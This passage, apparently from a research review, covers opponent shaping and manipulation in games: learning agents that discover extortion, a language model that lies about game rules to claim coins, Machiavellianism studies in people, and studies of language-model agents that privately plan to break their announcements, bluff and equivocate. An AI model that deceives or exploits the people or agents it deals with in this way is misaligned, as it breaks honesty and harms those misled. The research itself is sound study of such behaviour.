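The Cournot firms of the previous section show the effect. For a firm that produces x, the two derivatives are −x and −1, so the extra term always raises its output. With η = 0.5, a LOLA firm facing an ordinary learner settles at an output of 6, the same as the leader's. But if both firms use LOLA, each produces 4.8 and earns 11.52, less than the 16 that each would earn if both were ordinary learners. Each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that will reduce its output. *COLA* (2022) calls such behaviour "arrogant".

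In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners usually end up defecting, while two LOLA agents learn something close to tit-for-tat and cooperate. Each LOLA agent learns that the other will cooperate more if its cooperation is rewarded. LOLA also earned more than an ordinary learner when the two played each other.

LOLA accounts for only one learning step by the opponent, and its basic form requires the opponent's payoffs and strategy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method that removes both limits. M-FOS treats each episode of the game as a single move in a larger game. Between episodes, the opponent learns and M-FOS chooses its own strategy for the next one. M-FOS learns by trial and error to earn the most over the whole series, so it can learn to accept lower payoffs early on to change the opponent's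 later behaviour.

M-FOS discovered zero-determinant extortion when playing against ordinary learners, without being told to look for it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that once the learner cooperates consistently, M-FOS alternates between extortion and plain defection. This earns more than a fixed extorter could, and resembles the behavior of the firm that drove its rival out of the market and let it return. But two copies of M-FOS learned to cooperate when trained against each other. Lu and colleagues first paired M-FOS with ordinary learners, then gradually replaced them with another M-FOS agent.

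### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models, using two copies of a small model, gemma-2-2b-it. The opponent updated its strategy after each 20-round episode, while the shaper updated only after every five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes. When neither copy was a shaper, both learned to defect and got 1 point a round. When one was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10 over 100 games played after training. The result was nearly the same whether the opponent initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

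The shaper was exploiting mistakes that training had produced in its opponent, which could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. This isn't extortion in Press and Dyson's sense, since a target that chose its best reply to an extorter would never get less than 1. During training, the shaper first cooperated often enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself. An opponent that kept learning would have a strong incentive to start defecting, so the final scores probably overstate what the shaper could earn indefinitely.

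The same method can produce cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each is safer hunting hares alone. Without a shaper, 90% of runs ended with both hunting hares, and the average payoff across all runs was 1.30. With a shaper, both players averaged 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. Its opponent, whose payoffs stayed the same, then learned to cooperate and earned 2.86. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs didn't work, because its best choice was then to cooperate while the opponent defected.

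The players in these experiments could only choose actions. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) lets models talk in a game called Trust-and-Split. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both propose how many coins to take. They do best over many rounds if they report their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever values them more.

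Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model learns to raise its own payoff, led the models to claim all the coins, though they still reported their hands honestly to each other. A model trained this way against a fixed opponent, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand had won. For instance, it would claim the coins by saying that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had set to a low level of reasoning, accepted this. Here the manipulator did gain from a false belief that its target could have corrected from the rules.

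Piche and colleagues then trained models with Advantage Alignment, a simpler form of opponent shaping. An action's "advantage" for a player is how much better it turns out for that player than its usual play would. Write A₁ and A₂ for the current action's advantages for the learner and its opponent, and H for the total of the learner's past advantages, with recent ones counting more. The learner reinforces its action in proportion to

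A₁ + β · γ · H · A₂

where β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the discount on later payoffs. Suppose both equal 1, and an action costs the learner 1 but gives the opponent 3. If things have gone well and H is 2, the total is 5 and the learner will do this more often. If they have gone badly and H is −2, the total is −7 and it will do so less. The formula thus teaches the learner to reward good treatment and punish bad. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies it to investment.

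In Trust-and-Split, two models trained this way averaged 41.6 points each, compared with 27.5 for two greedy ones. Against a greedy model they got 26.2 to its 30.0, while models trained to maximise the joint total got only 17.5 to its 50.6. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to do as well as it could against one of these models, it learned to cooperate, so the shaping both protected the model and steered its opponent. However, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model family failed. The models were also not entirely fair, scoring 44.9 against unconditional cooperators, who got 37.1.

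### When extorters meet and keep learning

Two extorters with fixed strategies earn only the mutual-defection payoff against each other, but two that keep learning may do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on games of 100 rounds. Half their opponents were other learning agents, and half followed fixed rules chosen at random. The agents didn't know which kind they faced, so they learned to work out the opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.

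Weis and colleagues then studied the steps separately. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed rules and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because an agent that adapts to its opponent's behavior will also adapt to extortion. When they trained two such extorters against each other, both became more cooperative, because each pressed the other to cooperate and was adaptive enough to respond.

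Agents trained on the full mixture of opponents also ended up cooperating. Agents defected when Weis and colleagues told them whom they were playing or trained them only against other learners. Cooperation in these experiments therefore depended on the agents being open to extortion, and they were open to it because they had to adapt to unfamiliar opponents.

The most recent method, DUOS, learns its own rule for updating its strategy. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained this rule over many simulated lifetimes. The trained rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in earlier matches. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS and an ordinary learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%.

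DUOS achieves this by changing its strategy as it plays, whereas Press and Dyson's extorter can keep a fixed one. When Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final strategy unchanged from the first match onward, the ordinary learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds.

DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 93% of rounds overall and in nearly all of the final ones. This is weak evidence that self-interest alone leads to cooperation, because Lee and colleagues credited each player with the average of both payoffs when training DUOS against copies. But DUOS also had the highest average score in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against other methods, even though it lost six of its eight match-ups. Tit-for-tat similarly does well on total points without outscoring most of its opponents.

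DUOS did less well in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each gains if only the other swerves. Lee and colleagues matched it with M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, both trained only against ordinary learners, which can be pushed into swerving. Both drove straight at DUOS, which didn't swerve either, and most of their rounds ended in a crash.

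## How people who score high on Machiavellianism play

Clempner's game borrows its account of Machiavellian people from the psychologists Christie and Geis, who also published a questionnaire to measure how far a person accepts manipulation as a way of dealing with others. If the game-theoretic models describe people who score high on it, those people should predict others' choices well and choose best replies to those predictions. Experiments give fairly good evidence that high scorers keep more money for themselves. The evidence that they choose best replies is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that they predict choices better than other people do.

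### What the questionnaire measures

The standard version, Mach-IV, has 20 statements. According to *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, nine are about using deceit, nine about a cynical view of human nature and two about morality. *Dark Traits, Harassment and Rape Myths Acceptances Among University Students* gives the example "Anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble."

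*Machiavellianism and Adult Attachment in General Interpersonal Relationships and Close Relationships* explains how researchers score Machiavellianism. People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and half of the statements are reverse-scored, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Researchers add 20 to the sum of the ratings, which gives scores from 40 to 160. Someone who chose the middle answer every time would score 100.

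Mach-IV does not test skill, so a person who approves of flattery can still be bad at it. Because nearly half of the statements are about human nature, a wary person who expects to be cheated can also get a high score without wanting to cheat anyone. *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* reports a related criticism, that researchers mostly use a single total although the scale covers three different things. The difference between cynicism and deceit matters a good deal for the models, because cynicism is a belief about what others will do and deceit is a way of acting on beliefs.

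People's answers to the statements also aren't always consistent with each other. Psychologists measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the rest, and they usually want at least 0.7. Alpha was 0.73 in the adult attachment study but only 0.60 in the harassment study, which used a five-point version.

It's also unclear whether measures of Machiavellianism pick out a separate kind of person. *The relationship between emotional intelligence and the dark triad personality traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2018) cites two studies in which these measures had almost the same pattern of correlations as measures of psychopathy, a trait marked by a lack of remorse and empathy. Experts' descriptions of a typical Machiavellian didn't match the people who scored high.

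### Keeping more in trust games

In a trust game, the first player decides how much money to send to the second. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. The first player has to predict how much the second will return. The second player moves last and has nothing to predict, so a second player who cared only about money would return nothing.

Gunnthorsdottir, McCabe and Smith (2002), in *Using the Machiavellianism instrument to predict trustworthiness in a bargaining game*, found that high scorers were less likely to return money, but sent about as much as low scorers when they moved first. Szijjártó, Kocsor and Bereczkei (2018), in *Machiavellian Individuals' Reciprocation Tend to Be Smaller in a Trust Game*, got the same pattern from 116 university students, who each played both roles once for real money. The first player had 1,000 Hungarian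 forints, about $4, and the experimenter doubled whatever that player sent. These are the averages in forints for 37 low and 39 high scorers:

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Sent as first player | 547 | 532 |
| Returned as second player | 514 | 427 |
| Total earnings | 2,755 | 2,928 |

The difference in the amount sent could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are statistically significant but small. Across all the students, the correlation between score and money returned was −0.205, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in money returned. The "high" group also started just above 103, barely past the middle of the scale, whereas Christie and Geis used "high" only for scores above 120.

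High scorers earned 6% more, but not by outwitting anyone. The students believed they were playing a stranger, but the experimenter played the other role and controlled how much came back. Keeping money at the last move takes no foresight. The high scorers also didn't choose the best reply in money terms, because they returned more than four fifths as much as the low scorers did. Returning 427 forints could still have been their best reply if they also cared a little about fairness, but we would need a separate measure of how much they cared. Without one, any return would count as a best reply.

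*Machiavelli as a poker mate* (Palomaki et al., 2016) mentions a trust experiment in which high scorers were more likely to distrust their partners but were no less trustworthy themselves, the reverse of the other two results. Small effects are normal in this field. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality and cooperative behaviour in six economic games, including the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. The average correlations for the 51 traits lay between −0.18 and 0.26, so even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation.

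### When the partner can punish

A player who chooses best replies should treat a partner better when the partner can retaliate. In *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance*, Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) scanned people's brains while they played a game with and without a threat of punishment. Scientific American's *Crime and Punishment* reports that 23 male students played a version of the ultimatum game. According to a summary in *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact*, people who scored high on Machiavellianism gave the least when nobody could punish them, gave much more when somebody could, and earned more money.

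A best-replying player would behave this way, although the experiment hardly tested foresight, since the threat was part of the game. Spitzer and colleagues also found that high scorers had more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region they link to assessing the threat. The small sample is a serious weakness. With 23 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant, so a study this small can detect only large effects and tends to exaggerate the ones it finds.

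In *On the psychology and economics of antisocial personality*, Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2019) report a larger experiment with 182 volunteers. Investors and agents each started with 20 Swiss francs. The investor could send the agent 10 francs or nothing. The experimenters tripled any money sent, and the agent decided how much to return. In another version, the investor could then spend money to punish the agent, who lost 5 francs for every franc spent. Players kept the same role throughout but changed partners every round and never learned their partners' identities.

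Engelmann and colleagues didn't analyse Machiavellianism by itself. They combined many questionnaires into a score for "antisociality", which rises with Machiavellianism and falls with empathy, trustworthiness and agreeableness. The table compares people a quarter of the way up the range of scores with people three quarters of the way up, with amounts in francs:

| | Lower scorers | Higher scorers |
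|---|---|---|
| Chance of investing, no punishment | 68% | 57% |
| Return that investors expected, no punishment | 11.8 | 9.3 |
| Return that agents chose, no punishment | 13.1 | 9.1 |
| Return that agents chose, punishment possible | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Spent on punishing an agent who returned nothing | 2.25 | 4.72 |

The threat of punishment removed most of the difference between the two groups of agents, much as in the brain-scanning study. But higher scorers spent twice as much on punishing others, and they gained nothing by it because they wouldn't meet the same agent again. Investors chose their punishments in advance, for every amount the agent might return, so they weren't acting in a rage.

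This is hard to reconcile with another finding that Palomaki et al. describe. In an ultimatum game played once, high scorers on Machiavellianism accepted unfair offers more often than low scorers did, which is the best reply for someone who only wants money. In both games the player decides whether to pay to hurt someone who has been unfair, yet high scorers seem unusually cool-headed in the ultimatum game and unusually vengeful in the other.

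The vengefulness could come from some part of the composite score other than Machiavellianism. Schild, Scigala and Zettler, in *Multiple antisocial personalities?*, object that Engelmann and colleagues never checked whether the score predicts behaviour better than its parts do. In a preregistered study of 456 people, Schild and colleagues found that the score overlaps heavily with existing measures, correlating at −0.72 with the trait Honesty-Humility and at 0.71 with a general measure of "dark" personality.

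### Reading feelings and predicting choices

Introducing a brain-imaging study of the trust game, Bereczkei (2013) writes that Machiavellian people tend to succeed in games like these even though they do poorly on various tests of social understanding, especially mind-reading.

There is strong evidence that people who score high on Machiavellianism tend to have lower emotional intelligence. Miao and colleagues pooled 13 samples with 4,748 people and found a correlation of −0.29 between the two, after correcting for measurement error. The correlation was −0.27 when people rated their own emotional intelligence and −0.31 on tests with right and wrong answers, so high scorers aren't just being modest about themselves. In the samples that used Mach-IV, it was −0.37. Miao and colleagues also checked for publication bias and found it negligible. A later review, *The Complicated Relationship Between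 the Dark Triad and Emotional Intelligence* (2021), covered Machiavellianism together with narcissism and psychopathy. All but one of its 48 studies reported negative associations overall, though these varied between parts of emotional intelligence.

Emotional intelligence includes managing one's own and other people's feelings as well as recognising them, so a low total score doesn't necessarily mean that someone reads faces badly. Studies of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, are more relevant, but their results conflict. Some found that people who score high on Machiavellianism do worse, some found that they do better, and one by Paal and Bereczkei found no link.

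Evidence about how well people read emotions doesn't bear directly on the models, which need a manipulator to predict choices. The prosecutor in *Bayesian Persuasion* has to know how sure the judge must be before convicting, but doesn't need to know how the judge feels about it. Similarly, someone may recognise that a partner is angry without knowing whether the partner will turn down an offer of 30%. Reading emotions probably helps with some predictions, especially face to face, but a score on an emotion-reading test shouldn't be treated as a measure of how well someone predicts choices.

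Engelmann and colleagues measured investors' expectations directly, which is rare, by asking how much they expected back. Without punishment, agents returned 11.3 francs on average. Lower-scoring investors expected 11.8 francs, while higher-scoring investors expected 9.3, almost exactly what higher-scoring agents returned (9.1). Engelmann and colleagues conclude that antisocial people assume others are like themselves. An investor expecting 9.3 francs back would think that investing 10 loses money, but it actually made an average profit of 1.3 francs.

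However, investors gave their forecasts after deciding whether to invest. Engelmann, Schmid and colleagues (2018) mention in *The Dark Side of Personality*, an earlier version of the paper, that those who had sent nothing expected nothing back. If the averages in the table include those answers, they are low partly because some people didn't invest. Dividing each average by the share who invested suggests that the actual investors expected roughly 17 francs among lower scorers and 16 among higher scorers. Both groups would then have been far too optimistic, the higher scorers slightly less so. So the data don't establish that antisocial people predict worse, let alone better.

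The earlier version also described antisocial players more flatteringly, as strategists who accurately predicted how other antisocial players would behave. But the experiment matched players at random, so predictions that were accurate only for other antisocial players would not reliably predict what the next partner would do.

### Exploiting people without predicting them

The sources of players' earnings mostly explain Bereczkei's puzzle. In the version without punishment, an agent who receives an investment holds 50 francs. A higher scorer returns 9.1 of them, compared with 13.1 for a lower scorer, and so keeps 4 francs more. Higher-scoring investors invest less often, in 57% of rounds compared with 68%. Since investing earns an average profit of 1.3 francs, this loses them only about 0.15 francs a round. A player can therefore do well in this game with mediocre forecasts, just by keeping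 money that others would return.

If high scorers do exploit people without predicting them any better, Mach-IV measures willingness to exploit people, while the models describe the ability to foresee a reply and make use of it. A person's score, high or low, would then be weak evidence of whether they could carry out the D-Day feint or Press and Dyson's extortion.

A modeller could represent high scorers without giving them any extra depth of reasoning. They would lose less utility than other players from breaking a promise or keeping an unfair share, and would perhaps start with more pessimistic beliefs about everyone else. Clempner's 2017 game could include such a moral penalty but doesn't.

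### Skill that these games may not reveal

Defenders of the traditional picture can reply that a single round with an anonymous stranger gives a manipulator no chance to read the other player's face, study their past behaviour or profit from a false impression in a later round. An investor in Engelmann's experiment could only guess how people behave on average, but a skilled manipulator may be good at judging how individuals differ.

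In an experiment by Czibor and Bereczkei, which *Caring across Boundaries* summarises, players divided money between themselves and a common pool that benefited everyone. Players who scored high on Machiavellianism earned more by continually watching the others and adjusting their own moves. Their higher earnings aren't informative by themselves, because in the usual form of this game anyone who contributes less in a round earns more in that round. The watching and adjusting are more interesting because they resemble the learning that a manipulator would need.

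High scorers also seem to know when an audience matters. In *The Presence of Others, Prosocial Traits, Machiavellianism*, Bereczkei, Birkas and Kerekes (2010) asked people to volunteer for charity work, in public or anonymously. High scorers helped when others could see them but followed their own interests when anonymous. Similarly, the high scorers who accepted unfair offers in a single ultimatum game resisted exploitation in a repeated game, where refusing can bring better offers later.

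Palomaki et al. studied online poker and found that high scorers made larger bluffs but didn't bluff more often, and were more upset when an opponent trapped them. Larger bluffs show nerve, but they would show skill only if they worked more often than other people's bluffs or won more when they worked. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether high scorers bluff more skillfully, even with real stakes and experienced players.

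These findings make the objection reasonable, but they are mostly about how high scorers behave when circumstances change. An experiment could measure their foresight directly by letting them watch a partner for several rounds and paying them for correct predictions of that partner's next choice. A further test could use the learning computers from Dürsch and colleagues' study. If high scorers outdid the simulated player with perfect predictions more often than low scorers, they would have the capacity that the models describe.

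## Language-model agents that plan to mislead each other

When a person breaks a promise in an experiment, it is hard to tell whether they meant to when they made it. Language-model agents, programs that use a language model to choose their actions, can be asked to write down a plan that the other players never see. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The agents often planned to announce one action and take another. There is less evidence that language-model agents predict how others will respond, as the manipulator must in most of the earlier models.

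### Plan, announcement and action

In the experiment, five agents play the same game for ten rounds. At the start of each round, every agent writes a private plan for what it will do, what it will tell the others and how it will react to their announcements. The agents then make cheap-talk announcements of their intended actions one after another, so the later ones know what the earlier ones said. Finally, each agent chooses its action in private.

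After each round, the agents see everyone's announcements, actions and payoffs. They rate each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the ratings go into the prompt for the next plan. The full study tested 126 combinations of models, games and speaking order, 20 times each.

An agent breaks its announcement if it does something other than what it announced. Shi and colleagues call the break premeditated if the agent's plan already differed from its announcement. The table covers groups in which all five agents used the same model. It gives the percentage of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the percentage of those breaks that were premeditated.

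| Game | Temptation | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | Order an expensive dish when the group splits the bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| El Farol bar | Go to a bar that is fun only if at most two of the five go | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
| Tragedy of the commons | Catch more than a fair share of the fish | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
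| Volunteer's dilemma | Let someone else do a job that one player must do | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Public goods | Keep tokens while others pay into a shared pool | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Weakest link | Hold back effort in case someone else does | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Agents had planned over 90% of the breaks in the three cases with the highest rates, and about 79% of all breaks in the table. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteer's dilemma, whose agents mostly announced the action they had planned and then took a different one. Some of these changes may have been sensible reactions to what the others said, since an agent has a good reason to volunteer if no other agent says it will.

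No model was consistently honest or dishonest across the six games. Claude's rate ranged from 0% to 62%, GPT-5.2's from 15% to 97% and Llama's from 10% to 99%. The paper's conclusion gives a range of 0% to 98.6% "for the same model", but that range combines Claude's minimum with Llama's maximum.

The theory of cheap talk predicts some of this variation. In the weakest-link game, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and all five agents do best when everyone chooses the maximum. An agent that plans to work hard therefore has no reason to hide it. Claude never broke an announcement in this game, and GPT-5.2 broke fewer than in any other game.

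Experience made some agents more honest. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the diner's dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second. In the public goods game, the rate of broken announcements fell over the ten rounds from 97% to 5% for GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 8% for Claude. The Claude agents also began to contribute more, and their average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07. The GPT-5.2 agents ended with an average of 5.03, almost exactly what they would have earned by contributing nothing, so their greater honesty mostly consisted of admitting that they would not contribute.

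### Broken announcements that deceive nobody

In the diner's dilemma, five people split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap one is worth 5 and adds 2. Whatever the others order, a diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays 1.2 more, for a net gain of 3.8. Each of the others also pays 1.2 more. Each diner nets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

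A diner who cares only about its own payoff in that round should therefore ignore what the others announce. The GPT-5.2 agents did so, nearly always announcing "cheap" and ordering expensive, and each earned 2. They gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.17. By Sobel's definitions they lied, but they probably deceived hardly anyone after the first few rounds.

The Llama agents did the opposite, announcing "expensive" but ordering cheap, and averaged 2.99. They rated each other even lower, at 1.07, although each had benefited from the others' broken announcements. A high rate of broken announcements therefore does not measure harm.

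In the El Farol game, an agent that goes to the bar gets 10 if at most two agents go and −5 if more do, and an agent that stays home gets 0. In nearly every round, all five Llama agents announced that they would go and then stayed home. They planned these false announcements, perhaps to scare the others away, but only one agent went to the bar in 1,000 decisions. The agents saw an empty bar in round after round, yet they kept staying home when any one of them could have gone and collected 10.

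### When different models share a table

In mixed groups, some agents did much worse than others. A single Llama agent that announced first among four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma averaged 0.82, while the GPT-5.2 agents averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten rounds.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models interpret announcements. Llama seems to treat them as commitments and respond to "cheap" by ordering cheap, while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. The Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, with 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. This fits the explanation, because an agent that trusts announcements can be misled by more of them when it speaks last.

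Other results in the paper count against this explanation. Two diners' payoffs differ only when one orders expensive and the other cheap, and then by exactly 5. The average payoffs therefore imply that the GPT-5.2 and Claude agents ordered expensive practically every time, while the Llama agent that announced first chose cheap in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. But Llama gave the GPT-5.2 agents trust ratings of between 1.2 and 1.8, so it hardly trusted their announcements. And the Claude agents, who gained the most from Llama, were deceptive in only 14% of rounds, so they must usually have announced "expensive" and then ordered it.

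Llama therefore seems to have lost money mostly to agents that told it the truth. It either failed to see that ordering the expensive option always pays more, or kept cooperating in the hope that the others would join in. Continuing to cooperate works in a group of Llama agents.

The paper also measures "compliance", meaning how often an agent's action matches what another agent announced. The Claude agents complied with Llama more often than Llama complied with them. A match doesn't show that the announcement influenced the action, though, because a diner who always orders the expensive meal will "comply" with anyone who announces "expensive".

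The gap also depended on the mix of agents. In a group of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the paper reports that Llama was ahead, by 4.38 to 1.53. This would mean that the GPT-5.2 agents ordered cheaply about 90% of the time, which they never did among themselves, so the table may contain an error. In the El Farol game, a single GPT-5.2 agent among Llama agents broke its announcements in at most 44% of rounds, and the Llama agents broke theirs in 98%. With two GPT-5.2 agents in the group, the reported figures are 93% for GPT-5.2 and 43% for Llama, so the labels may have been switched.

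When Claude and GPT-5.2 agents played the diner's dilemma together, they all ordered the expensive meal and earned a payoff of 2. In the case that Shi and colleagues describe, nearly all of them falsely announced "cheap" in the first round, but by the fourth they all truthfully announced "expensive". Payoffs stayed the same while trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, which showed only that the agents were doing what they said.

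### Replying to what others do

One El Farol result is good evidence of prediction. When a single Claude agent announced last among four Llama agents, it averaged 8.55 out of a possible 10. It must have gone to the bar in most rounds, even though the Llama agents usually said they were going. They broke 99% of their announcements, and Claude evidently learned to ignore these and respond to their actual behavior. This did not hurt the Llama agents, since they would have stayed home anyway.

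Poker gives an agent reason to study its opponents. *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, April 2026) reports on Texas Hold'em games between three copies of Claude Sonnet, played in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep written notes from one hand to the next. Some notes described opponents, and some predicted how an opponent would react to the writer's own play.

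The agents used their notes to bluff. One wrote that a player called Doyle folded to aggressive betting late in the hand, then raised three times with a nine and a six until Doyle folded. Bluffs based on a model of the opponent occurred in 18.2% of hands when the agents had notes and advice on poker strategy, and in 11.6% when they had notes alone. Agents without notes also bluffed, but never based those bluffs on a model of the opponent.

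However, the notes weren't reliable. Lin and Hou compared 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents played, and 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table. With so few cases, chance could easily produce this result (p = 0.50), and the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 68%. The more emphatic descriptions tended to be about players who differed more from the average, so the agents could perhaps tell which players were unusual without knowing how they differed.

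Three copies of one model may also differ little in how they play, as Lin and Hou acknowledge. A stronger test would use opponents that play differently. The benefit to the note-takers is also uncertain. The gap between the richest and poorest player was about twice as large when agents had notes as well as advice, but it varied so much between sessions that the difference wasn't statistically significant.

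Lin and Hou had language models grade the agents' reasoning about opponents from their notes. Agents that were forbidden to write notes scored zero partly because of this grading method, which weakens the comparison between the two groups. Lin and Hou suggest a further test in which agents reflect on their opponents but can't save what they write.

### Better payoffs without better predictions

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tested prediction more directly in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (August 2026). They compared 251 people with GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using model data collected between August and October 2025.

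One of the two games was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by shirking only if the employer doesn't inspect. People and models played the employee for 150 rounds against a computer that tracked their choices and considered how its own past choices would affect their expectations.

GPT-5 averaged 0.533 a round, about the same as people (0.545). The older models did badly until the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. With this prompt, GPT-4.1's average rose from 0.371 to 0.556 and DeepSeek's from 0.359 to 0.502. Gemini's also rose but remained below the average for people.

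The predictions were mostly poor. GPT-4.1 did better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance, and Gemini worse. A simpler explanation for DeepSeek's gain is that the prompt made it less predictable. As the employee, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4% of rounds without the prompt and 39.6% with it, and an employer learns to inspect an employee who nearly always shirks. Random variation could also have raised DeepSeek's payoff.

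Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the players' choices. The "influence play" model best fitted people, GPT-5 and the prompted versions of GPT-4.1 and Gemini. In this model, a player considers how its own actions change what the opponent expects, which is close to what a manipulator does. But Gemini's below-chance forecasts show that a good fit doesn't require accurate prediction. The model fitted to GPT-5 also failed to reproduce how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking.

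The strongest evidence of prediction comes from rock-paper-scissors against three programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2 and played 40 rounds each. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three. Its score rose as the opponent became more sophisticated, while people's scores fell slightly and DeepSeek's fell sharply. GPT-5 also seemed to adjust its depth of reasoning to each opponent, which people did reliably only against the simplest one.

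Conditions favoured the models, because they could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Because the opponents followed fixed rules, GPT-5's results are good evidence that it can work out a rule and exploit it, as participants did when they outwitted the computer firms in Dürsch and colleagues' experiment. The games did not test whether GPT-5 could predict an opponent that was trying to predict it.

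### How deep is their reasoning?

Another approach is to estimate a model's level of reasoning, as defined in level-k theory. *CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, August 2025) did this for six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models played 15 two-player games against each other for 30 rounds each. Liu and colleagues then calculated which mixture of levels best explained the models' choices.

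The average levels ranged from 0.66 for DeepSeek to 1.13 for Llama 3.1. When the language models could see all the earlier rounds, the range rose to 1.03–1.54. Liu and colleagues also fitted a version of the cognitive hierarchy model, which gave averages of 1.07 to 1.32 when the language models could see the earlier rounds. Camerer and colleagues found about 1.5 for people, but the games were different, so the comparison is only rough.

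In another condition, each model first discussed the game with an adviser, a second copy of itself. This lowered the estimated level of every model except DeepSeek. GPT-4o's fell from 1.10 to 0.60.

An agent can reason deeply and still be assigned a low level. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games used, every level above 0 defects, so an agent that cooperates in the hope that its partner will cooperate later looks like one that chooses at random. The Llama agents that ordered cheap dishes and earned 2.99 each would also have scored low on this measure.

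Liu and colleagues count each model's similar play against every opponent as a strength of their method. Stable scores are convenient in a benchmark, but a manipulator should adapt its play to its target.

### Vague talk in hidden-role games

In hidden-role games, a few players have a secret reason to mislead the rest. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026), Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text-based games of *Among Us* in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates with jobs to finish. The impostors try to kill them without getting caught. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject.

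Milkowski and Weninger used Google's Gemini model to sort misleading remarks into types. Of the remarks, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. They suggest that safety training discourages false statements but not evasive ones. This is plausible, but they didn't compare models with different training.

The 91.2% figure probably includes a lot of innocent vagueness. The published categories were falsification, concealment, equivocation and unusable text, with none for honest remarks. One example of equivocation is a player saying they were near the storage room but "didn't really see what happened", which a crewmate could say truthfully.

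None of the three kinds of deception predicted who won. Equivocation increased with the number of ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to growing suspicion. However, games with more ejections also have more meetings, so players have more chances to say something vague.

Winning would also be an imperfect measure of skill at deception. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a much larger competition, held in 2025, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents and played 29,571 games. One of its four games was Secret Mafia, where two sides with hidden roles try to eliminate each other. Agents in this game made so many invalid moves that their ranking partly depended on surviving their opponents' errors. The organisers found the results easier to interpret for the prisoner's dilemma and for Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between battlefields.

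Researchers have also tested how well newer models detect deception. For *AVCORP*, released in November 2026, Saad, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 250 games of Avalon, in which three good players try to identify two evil ones. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on this collection. In 25 games it hadn't seen, it identified deceivers better than GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

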